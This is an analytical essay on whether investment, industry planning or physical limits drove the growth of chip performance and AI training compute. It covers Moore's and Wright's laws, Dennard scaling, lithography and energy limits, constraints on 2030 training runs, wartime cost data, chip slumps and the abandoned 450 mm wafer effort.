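| 0.13 micrometres | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 micrometres (sold as 90 nm) | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 micrometres (sold as 65 nm) | 2010 | January 2006 |

The comparison is loose because the roadmap's dates refer to memory chips and process node names were becoming less exact descriptions of size. But differences in definition are too small to explain a lead of three or four years. Moore's explanation, quoted in The Technium, is that once companies recognised the three-year cycle, they moved to a two-year one to get ahead of competitors.

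These dates are stronger evidence that investment drove the growth than that joint planning did. If the roadmap had determined the pace, chips would have arrived on the planned dates. It seems instead to have set a minimum pace, which let suppliers prepare and gave every chipmaker a date to beat.

For an earlier plan, a government advisory committee had tested whether the industry wanted to go faster. In 1991 it asked nearly 100 specialists whether American firms could reach 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about a generation ahead of existing forecasts. Spencer and Seidel recall a general sense that they could. The doubt was whether it would be profitable. Competition led the industry to reach 0.13 micrometres only a year or so after 2000, the date that had looked uneconomic.

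Disk drives are a useful comparison because IBM controlled the pace of improvement for so long. It held the key patents, and until about 1990 it raised the density of its drives by about 25% a year, which kept its profits comfortable. When smaller rivals began to improve faster, IBM set itself a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s, density was more than doubling every year. Growth in research spending is the most obvious reason, but engineers also made discoveries in those years that money alone could not have guaranteed.

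### Laws of matter or laws of Congress

The disk drive figures come from an essay in The Technium by the writer Kevin Kelly, which mostly argues the other way. Kelly believes that the exponential trend originates in the technology itself. His best evidence is that such trends began before anyone had described them, so people cannot have been fulfilling a prophecy. Magnetic storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, long before anyone described the trend. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published similar curves for reading and writing DNA, reviewers told him that they knew of no evidence that sequencing costs were falling that way. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has traced the growth in calculations per dollar back to 1900, through five technologies.

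The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. Mody explains the comparison this way: the leading institutions of the chip industry agreed to keep the trend going because it helped them coordinate. If the world economy collapsed or people stopped buying processors, the trend would end, regardless of what was technically possible with silicon. Mody largely agrees, but adds that hardly anyone in the industry experiences the law as a choice. Each company feels bound by it because it assumes that its suppliers and competitors are bound too.

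Kelly's evidence about timing counts against shared planning as the origin of the trend. The first industry-wide roadmap workshops took place 22 years after Moore's article, so roadmaps explain at most how the trend continued. The evidence counts much less against investment, because companies were spending money on better calculators in 1900 without any theory of exponential growth.

Kelly holds that the direction of progress is inevitable, but he also concedes that its speed depends on economics. He supposes that chips would have improved more slowly in a world under Soviet rule. Compute growth of four or five times a year is a matter of speed, so someone who accepts everything in Kelly's essay can still believe that a loss of funding would cut that growth sharply.

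Kelly's other objection is harder to answer. If belief and money produce exponential progress, they should have done so in other technologies too. Investors would have welcomed solar cells and batteries that improved like chips, but Kelly, writing in about 2009, found that neither did. He rejects the usual reply that chemistry limits batteries, because chipmaking is also a chemical process.

Later price declines weaken his examples. Solar panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s, halving roughly every three years. Battery pack prices fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, halving about every four years. Both declines followed heavy investment and public subsidy, including German payments for solar power and Chinese support for factories. For comparison, Spencer and Seidel put the fall in the cost of chip components at up to 30% a year, or a halving about every two years. So money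 has produced exponential progress in other industries, though more slowly than in chips.

However, no other manufactured product has improved by as much for as long. Kelly counts 25 doublings in chips over five decades, a more than 33-million-fold increase. A commercial solar panel already converts more than a fifth of the sunlight that hits it, so its efficiency could never rise even fivefold. For decades, making a transistor smaller also made it cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient, an advantage few other technologies have had. Kelly notes that steady exponential progress occurs mostly in technologies that people can shrink, and hardly ever in those, such as aircraft, that must get bigger and use more energy.

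The physics of shrinking transistors must therefore have been unusually favourable, so it was a driver of the growth alongside investment and planning. It also gave people reason to expect further progress. Carver Mead, the physicist who popularised the phrase "Moore's law", said that the law is about human belief. But his own calculations had shown that smaller transistors would work better, and each successful generation made the next one easier to believe in. A roadmap for doubling the speed of airliners every two years would not have had this support from physics.

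### Scaling laws and product plans

Training compute grew under similar conditions. A much larger training run requires memory makers, packaging plants, data centre builders and power companies to expand before anyone knows how good the model will be. Two kinds of public statement have given them a basis for planning.

One is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of a language model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as compute rises:

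loss ≈ constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The gain is small, but the relationship held across a vast range of model sizes, so a laboratory could estimate the result of a large run from small, cheap ones. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. The recommended way to use compute changed, much as Moore's doubling time had in 1975, but developers still expected more compute to bring better models.

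The other is the chip designer's published product plan. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented chips for each year up to 2028 and told customers that the schedule was meant to help them plan their data centres. This resembles the role Lécuyer describes for Intel, in which a dominant company announces a pace and its suppliers and customers invest to match it.

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Executives often explained such spending by pointing to their rivals. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that for his company the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, an argument that a memory maker could also have made in 1983.

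Scaling laws probably did not start the growth, given the order of events. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan's paper came out. It committed much more, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, just after ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted to use such a model. Epoch AI's growth rates also show no clear jump after 2020. As with Moore's law, the trend was already years old when a published formula encouraged people to continue it.

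The formula may still have helped keep growth going. A laboratory could quintuple a $10,000 experiment on a hunch, but to quintuple a $100 million run it has to persuade a board or an outside investor, and a formula that has predicted earlier results is a strong argument. There is no public record of how much the formula influenced those decisions.

### Where the comparison is weak

Moore's law gave every chip supplier a deadline, whereas Kaplan's scaling law gives the same result whether the next tenfold increase in compute takes one year or ten. Nvidia's plans include dates for chips, but AI developers keep their plans secret. Unlike the chip industry, they have no public roadmap for the size of training runs that a power company could use to see how much electricity they will need in 2030. Coordination in the strict sense has therefore played a smaller part in training compute than in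 chips. The main similarity between the two industries is investment by competing companies.

The formula also predicts a model's loss rather than its sales. A chipmaker that reached the next generation of chips could count on selling cheaper memory to customers who already bought memory, but an AI developer that lowers its model's loss by 11% does not know what new things the model will be able to do or what anyone will pay for them.

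Chipmaking and AI differ most in how they paid for their growth. Spencer and Seidel report that chip sales grew by more than 15% a year for several decades. The cost of a fab doubled every four years, or about 19% a year, so sales nearly kept up, and sales of each generation of chips could largely fund the next. The cost of training a frontier model has grown at least 2.4x a year, so it rises as much in two years as the cost of a fab did in ten. AI companies can sustain that only if their revenue grows extraordinarily fast or investors keep covering the gap. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors through the slump of the mid-1980s, but AI developers have not yet shown that they could maintain their rate of growth through a bad year.

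## What physical limits have stopped, and what they may stop next

Investment kept transistors shrinking for decades, but since 2004 it has done little to make processor clocks faster. Physical limits often close one route to more computing power and leave others open, as happened here. They can also make the next improvement more expensive, or cap the total computing power that any budget could buy. The chip industry has run into the first two effects. No AI developer is known to have reached a cap on the total, so estimates of where one lies depend heavily on their assumptions.

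### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor switches a current on or off when the voltage at its gate changes. The clock sets how often this can happen, so a faster clock gets more calculations out of the same circuit. Each switch uses a little energy, because it charges or discharges the transistor and its wiring. A switching transistor's power use is roughly

power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

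where capacitance measures how much charge the parts hold at a given voltage.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what would happen if engineers shrank every part of a transistor and lowered its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, about one generation of Moore's law, capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49. The smaller transistor also switches faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Multiplied together, these changes halve the power each transistor uses. Its area halves too, so a square millimetre holds twice as many transistors and gives off no more heat. While this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, lasted, each generation could do about 2.8 times as much work as the one before for the same area and power.

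Dennard scaling required supply voltages to keep falling, which meant also lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The 60-millivolt minimum follows from the thermal motion of electrons at room temperature, so better manufacturing can't reduce it in a conventional transistor. Insulating layers had also become so thin that electrons passed through them. Leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometres, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

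If a new generation of chips has smaller, faster transistors but the same voltage, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chipmakers avoided this by holding clock speeds down. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and Intel dropped its plans for a 4 GHz version. Clock speeds have been flat since that year, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Nvidia's H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz but has 80 billion transistors, about 640 times as many as that Pentium 4.

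Designers used the additional transistors to build more processing units that work in parallel. Many programs gain little from this. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in order, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Neural networks gain far more, because most of their multiplications don't depend on one another. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips designed for games. AI therefore hardly needed the faster individual processors that Dennard scaling had provided, and the end of that scaling gave chipmakers a reason to invest in the parallel hardware AI did need.

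Engineers later solved much of the leakage problem. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would soon use more power than switching. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around an upright fin of silicon and shuts off the current more completely. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use. However, supply voltages are still about 0.7 volts, and clock speeds never resumed their old growth. The stall in clock speeds is strong evidence that money and planning don't always determine the rate of progress, since a company that could have doubled clock speeds would have made a fortune. But clock speed is only one part of chip speed, and the speed of AI chips has still grown about 1.4x a year.

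### How a limit on light became a bill

Light spreads out as it passes through the fine gaps in a mask, so a lithography machine can't print arbitrarily small patterns. The smallest feature it can print is

feature size = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k covers everything else, including mask design and the light-sensitive coating. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25. The table uses that value, although factories work slightly above it.

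| Light | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, in air | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 193 nm, with water under the lens | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| 13.5 nm, newest EUV machines | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the deep ultraviolet light used before it. But the first production EUV machines could print features only 3.5 times smaller than the older water-immersion machines could, because their mirrors focus light into a narrower cone.

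Chipmakers got below 36 nm without EUV by printing every second line, then filling in the lines between. Two rounds of printing halve the spacing and four quarter it, but each round requires more processing and more precise alignment. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018. The limit on 193 nm light therefore made smaller features more expensive but didn't prevent them. EUV, whose development TSMC and its rivals had helped to fund, replaced several rounds with one, but the machines were also expensive. The best 193 nm machines cost very roughly €75 million each, standard EUV machines around €200 million and the newest EUV machines about €350 million.

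Moore originally framed his law in terms of cost, and by that measure it may have ended in 2011. Asterisk cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling that year, at the 28 nm node, and has risen since. AI calculations kept getting cheaper anyway, partly because chips used lower-precision numbers and more specialised circuits.

Process node names make transistors sound closer to atomic size than they are. Gates on a 3 nm chip are about 48 nm apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects 38 nm by 2037. If spacing shrank that much in both directions, a chip would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors per layer after 15 years. Most further gains in density would have to come from stacking layers of transistors, which makes it harder to remove heat.

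### How much energy a calculation must use

The most distant limit on computing comes from thermodynamics. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

energy ≥ Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ because they omit the factor of ln 2, an error too small to affect their conclusions. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the one-bit minimum. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but still very large. The limit assumes only that the chip erases information and runs at a given temperature. In principle, a reversible computer could use less energy because it avoids erasing information.

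Conventional chips will reach other limits much sooner, partly because they have to charge wires. Charging a wire 240 nanometres long, about the average that Ho and colleagues infer for each transistor in an H100, takes about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum at today's voltages. Their estimate adds the two main uses of energy in a calculation:

energy per operation = transistors switched × energy per switch + wires charged × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²

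One estimate of future chip efficiency starts with a plausible range for each quantity in an ideal chip, such as 30 to 3,000 for the number of transistors switched and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage. Values are drawn at random from these ranges many times, and the efficiency is calculated each time. The central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising.

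The estimate covers digital chips that keep memory separate from logic, store information as electric charge and lose the charge's energy as heat with each switch. A different kind of computer could exceed it. The estimate is also optimistic, because it counts only the short wires inside a calculating unit and ignores the energy used to fetch data from external memory, which is large in an H100.

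Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by a factor of about 1.28 a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100, which came out in 2022, would take until about 2044. If only a 40-fold improvement is possible, progress would stop around 2037. Both dates are too late for this limit to explain any past slowdown or to matter much in a forecast to 2030. When chips do reach the limit, it would affect costs first. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. If efficiency stopped improving while chips kept getting cheaper, electricity would take a growing share of each training budget.

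### The largest training run possible in 2030

At least one forecast of a limit on training has already failed. The Asterisk essay, published in 2023, reported that chips had become 90,000 times faster over 20 years, while the speed at which they could read memory had grown only 30-fold. It forecast that training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 if that trend continued and developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double. Only two years later, Grok 4 used about 24 times the compute of GPT-4. Developers had bought high-bandwidth memory, which the essay priced at $120 per gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary memory. They had also spread each model over more chips, each with its own memory. The essay had named high-bandwidth memory as a possible solution but expected heat to restrict it.

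In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, when the largest run would need about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It tried to cover the main constraints together, estimating how large a run each would allow. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, or an equivalent amount of image or video.

| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
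|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | (time for steps that must happen in order) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. It ranked power as the tightest constraint, followed by chips. These constraints leave less room for the faster growth of frontier language models, whose training compute has risen 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 and about 1.6 × 10³⁰ by mid-2030. The mid-2030 figure is well above 9 × 10²⁹, Epoch AI's central estimate for the chip limit.

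Latency comes closest to a true physical limit. Developers train a model on batches of data, and each batch has to pass through every layer and back before the next can start. Epoch AI estimated a minimum of about 120 microseconds per layer, so a batch takes at least about a tenth of a second to pass through a model with 850 layers. A nine-month run has time for roughly 230 million batches. At 60 million tokens each, that is enough data to train a model of 700 trillion parameters, using about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Beyond a certain batch size, additional data adds little to each step. Communication takes longer between servers than within them, which lowers the estimate to the range in the table.

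Yet most of this delay comes from engineering rather than the speed of light. A single step within a server takes about 14 microseconds, long enough for light to travel nearly 3 kilometres through optical fibre, while the chips are less than a metre apart. Epoch AI, whose estimate assumed servers of eight chips, suggested larger servers as one remedy, and Nvidia has since begun selling racks that link 72. The speed of light matters more when training is spread across distant sites. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, and no investment can shorten that. Still, Epoch AI found that such a network could support a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if latency were the only obstacle.

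Data is the most uncertain constraint. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, more than 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Nobody knows how much images and video can add. Developers can also use a model to generate data and keep the parts that pass a check. Epoch AI thought this might double the compute needed for a given result, but its study left such data out of its estimates. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task. According to xAI, Grok 4 used about as much compute for this as for its initial training. That makes a shortage of human writing less likely to stop compute growth by 2030, although the method works best for tasks with answers that a program can check.

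### Memory, where money has mostly raised the price

Money can relieve shortages of power and chips, but only after a delay. Epoch AI's forecast for chips has held up well so far. Its study projected that the number of AI processors made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. Together, these rates would make the computing power added each year grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 annually, and the actual factor since 2024 has been 2.5. Demand has grown even faster, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* described it in November 2026 as still outstripping supply.

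Memory is now one of the tightest inputs. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM and comes from the same factories as other DRAM. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier but shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

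AI companies got more memory by outbidding other buyers. Engadget reports that high-bandwidth memory is about 20% of DRAM production in 2026 and could approach 30% in 2027. But AI companies can't keep taking memory from phones and laptops for long. AI data centres already use about 70% of the DRAM supply, so taking all the rest would give them only 43% more. After that, they would need new factories or chips that use less memory.

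A Samsung executive has called the limit on memory supply "physical," according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026, in Russian). Newer high-bandwidth memory needs larger pieces of silicon, so fewer fit on a wafer. The number of wafers, however, depends on how many factories companies have built. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* notes that one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will not start production until that year.

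Memory makers benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds memory products and also profits from high prices, expects supply to stay short until at least late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the opposite risk, that the new factories will eventually produce too much.

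The total supply of chips also limits how long leading developers can grow faster than the market. If a developer's compute grows 5x a year while the world's grows 2.5x, its share doubles every year. At that rate, a developer that starts with a tenth of the world's compute would have all of it in just over three years. Epoch AI expects growth in total chip production to limit the top laboratories' growth within a few years.

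### Power, where the problem is delivery

Epoch AI based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s drawing up to 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three, which leaves about 6 GW. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, they would need about 17 GW.

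Reports of a power crisis often rest on a comparison by the insurance broker Howden, which Arshad (2026) summarises in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Since 2000, US data centres' demand for power has grown 19% a year and the grid has grown 2%. These are growth rates, so they don't show that demand exceeds supply tenfold, as TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* claims. Data centres took up about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth would require about 1% of the grid's capacity in a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by about 2030.

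The more immediate problem is getting electricity to data centres. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the US already has enough power for them but can't deliver it where they need it. Their total demand is also uncertain. Developers have requested 1,066 GW of grid connections, about 83% of US generating capacity, but many file the same project with several utilities. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the total. When the utility company Exelon began asking for financial guarantees, its list of likely data centre projects shrank from 18 GW to 11 GW.

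Companies can avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines at its sites, TechRadar reports. But turbines are now scarce as well, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has strained gas supplies. Regulators can also refuse permission. In New Mexico, they blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself against delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

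The outlook for power has improved since Epoch AI's study, which projected about 30 GW for AI in the US by 2030. The International Energy Agency now expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres by then, three quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. If the US keeps its recent share of AI computing, about 72%, it would get roughly 65 GW of the new AI capacity. But delays could remove much of this improvement. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data centre capacity may be built in the near term, and half of 65 GW is close to Epoch AI's figure.

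Epoch AI's ranking may therefore have reversed, at least for now. If power were the tighter constraint, unused chips would pile up, and buyers would have less reason to pay several times last year's price for memory. But some buyers may be stockpiling memory for data centres that will open late, and chipmakers may not know how many of their chips are unused.

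## Evidence that separates the effect of money from the effect of physics

Chip output, research budgets and chip performance all grew exponentially for decades, so the same curves fit whether spending, time or the physical properties of silicon caused the progress. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which spending and progress did not move together, such as wars, slumps, abandoned projects and blocked shipping lanes.

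### Two laws that fit the same past

Forecasters often use "Moore's law" broadly, to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A loss of funding therefore slows progress under Wright's law, because factories make less, but has no effect under Moore's law.

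If production grows exponentially, nobody can tell the two apart. With t for time in years:

if cost = A × e^(−mt) and cumulative output = B × e^(gt),

then cost = A × (cumulative output ÷ B)^(−m/g)

The first line combines Moore's law with steady growth in output. Solving the output equation for t and substituting the result into the cost equation gives Wright's law. Suppose that computing per dollar on AI chips grows 1.38x each year while the chips' cumulative output grows 2.5x. The cost of computing then falls by 28% a year or, equivalently, by 22% with each doubling of cumulative output.

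*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium and beer. It fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast later costs and measured the error, then repeated this for other years. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The size of the error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law used.

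Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that predicts cost from both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they could not tell how much of the fall in cost was due to each factor. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found little difference between forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was too high, the other usually was too, by a similar amount.

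Lower costs raise production, so even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show that production lowers costs. Suppose factories learn nothing from experience, and outside inventions cut costs by 10% a year. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and demand also grows by 10% a year for other reasons, output grows by about 20% a year. An analyst would then find that costs fell by about 29% with each doubling of output.

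### Factories in wartime

During the Second World War, the US armed forces bought weapons because of events on the battlefield, whatever the weapons cost. Orders rose suddenly and later fell, so output did not follow an exponential curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this to estimate the effects of experience and time separately:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−b) × e^(−at)

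Here b measures the effect of experience, and a measures progress that would have happened anyway. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why the period is useful. Monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling as the total number built rose.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the total fall due to time |
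|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, hours per unit fell by about 6.6% a month. Experience accounts for 4.4 percentage points of this and time for 2.2. Lafond and colleagues conclude from all three datasets that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The contract prices provide the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the War Department has its own time trend.

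The share due to time includes everything that didn't depend on making more of a particular product, such as ideas from other industries and government research. Money paid for much of that too, so this share doesn't isolate the effect of physics. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, so they could not measure its effect. Their study is good evidence that orders alone can push costs down, but it cannot show how costs would have moved if all spending had stopped.

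The wartime evidence applies only partly to chips. Wartime factories mostly repeated fixed designs, whereas most progress in chips comes from replacing the design and the process every few years. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested how far experience carries over in a 1994 study of seven generations of DRAM. Within a generation, costs fell by about 20% for each doubling of output, but experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. Making more of a given chip lowers its cost but does much less to produce the next one, which depends on research.

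The laws differ greatly when AI chip sales stop growing. The table continues the earlier example and assumes that sales, measured in computing power, stay flat after years of growth at 2.5x. The last column gives each law half the weight, as the wartime results suggest.

| Years after sales stop growing | Gain per dollar, Moore's law | Gain per dollar, Wright's law | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
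| 1 | 1.38x | 1.26x | 1.32x |
| 2 | 1.38x | 1.15x | 1.26x |
| 3 | 1.38x | 1.10x | 1.23x |

These gains lower the cost of making chips, but buyers pay a price that includes Nvidia's gross margin of 70–75%. In a slump, Nvidia could cut prices, so buyers might get more compute per dollar for a while even as manufacturing progress slowed.

### More researchers for each doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure measures spending rather than a count of people. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, reports that each researcher's contribution to chip progress falls by about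 6.8% a year.

Research effort had to grow about 7% a year just to maintain the steady pace of Moore's law, which counts heavily against the idea that chips improve simply because time passes. If each doubling is harder only because chips are already denser, a rough calculation suggests that freezing research effort at its 1971 level would have stretched the doubling time from two years to about eight by 2014. Density would have risen about a thousandfold over that period, instead of roughly three-millionfold.

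But the same figures show that money buys less and less. Physics is one likely reason, since engineers must now control current leakage and print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use. However, larger and more complicated designs would also need more people. Either way, the difficulty has risen gradually, and the data show no sign of an abrupt limit.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the draft, objects that the result is unsurprising. It argues that after 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first did, so there is no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder" and of treating exponential growth as normal, but it doesn't change the forecast, because on either reading the growth rate keeps falling if the research budget stays flat.

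But it does so slowly. If the industry froze its research effort for two years, the pace would drop by about 13%, stretching a 24-month cycle to 27 or 28 months. A delay that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering trouble.

### The slumps of 2001 and 2008–09

Chipmakers cut investment sharply in both downturns. Annual sales of chipmaking equipment fell from about $48 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2002, and from about $43 billion in 2007 to $16 billion in 2009. If new nodes arrived at a rate proportional to this spending, a two-year cycle would have stretched to about five years, whereas if only time mattered, it would have stayed at two.

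| Process node | First processors | Months since the previous node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 micrometres | July 2001 | 21 |
| 90 nm | February 2004 | 31 |
| 65 nm | January 2006 | 23 |
| 45 nm | November 2007 | 22 |
| 32 nm | January 2010 | 26 |
| 22 nm | April 2012 | 27 |

The 90 nm node took ten months longer than the one before it, counting from Intel's first 90 nm desktop chip. (Kyu dates the node to May 2004, when a later laptop chip came out.) The slump may have caused some of the delay, but Dennard scaling also broke down at 90 nm, which gave designers a hard physical problem to solve. The 65 nm node followed after a normal interval of about two years. In the second slump the interval grew by only four months, and it stayed long in the recovery, when money had returned. Neither episode resembles a five-year cycle.

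The main reason is probably that the leading companies protected the spending needed for new nodes. Intel raised its capital spending to more than $7 billion in 2001, and in February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, it announced $7 billion for 32 nm factories in the US. Chipmakers instead cut capacity, which they could add back later, and equipment sales more than doubled in 2010.

Wright's law is also consistent with these tests, which limits what they can show. When output grows about 15% a year, cumulative output equals roughly seven years of current production. A year in which output falls by a fifth still raises the total by about 11%, so learning slows by a quarter for that year and then recovers. At the 2.5x annual growth of AI chips, all the computing power ever sold equals little more than one year of current sales. Even a short slump would therefore slow learning much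 more than the 2001 slump did.

Extra money also has a limited effect on how quickly new nodes arrive. At a symposium held during the 2001 downturn, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said that the research for each generation takes at least about two years (National Academies, *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*).

Intel's later trouble with its 10 nm process is evidence against the simple claim that investment sets the pace of progress. The process reached the mass market in 2019, about three years late, although the company had been earning record profits. TSMC was already selling comparable 7 nm chips by then, so the delay was not due to a physical limit. Intel had chosen a difficult set of techniques and could not fix the problems quickly by spending more. The industry as a whole kept advancing because it had a second company at the frontier.

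### Why 450 mm wafers failed

A larger wafer spreads the cost of each processing step over more chips. Moving from 300 mm to 450 mm would have given each wafer 2.25 times the area, and supporters hoped to cut the cost of a chip by about 30%. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they aimed for a pilot line by 2012. They later set up a joint development programme with IBM and GlobalFoundries in Albany, New York.

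The physical problems with bigger wafers looked solvable. Bigger wafers sag and vibrate more and are harder to treat evenly, but the Albany programme could show patterned wafers by 2014. A physical explanation of the failure would need an obstacle that engineers could not overcome.

An explanation based on money and coordination fits better. George Scalise, then head of the American chip industry's trade association, told the 2001 symposium that IBM had led the move from four-inch to six-inch wafers and that Intel had largely driven the next one. But the move to 300 mm was far too expensive for one company to lead. According to the National Academies record, equipment makers relied on the dates in the industry's roadmap, developed their 300 mm machines too early, and had to carry the cost while chipmakers waited out a weak market.

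When chipmakers again asked for new machines, the suppliers had good reason to hesitate. Redesigning nearly every tool would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the handful of customers would then need fewer machines. Equipment sales also collapsed within months of the 2008 announcement. After ASML paused its work, Intel delayed its plans, and the programme wound down a few years later.

Still, the project may have been dropped because it was a poor investment, in which case better coordination would only have ended it sooner. Lithography machines print a wafer one small area at a time, so a larger wafer saves little on lithography, which was becoming the most expensive step. Chipmakers kept introducing new nodes on 300 mm wafers. Dropping the project meant giving up some savings on each chip, but it had no visible effect on density.

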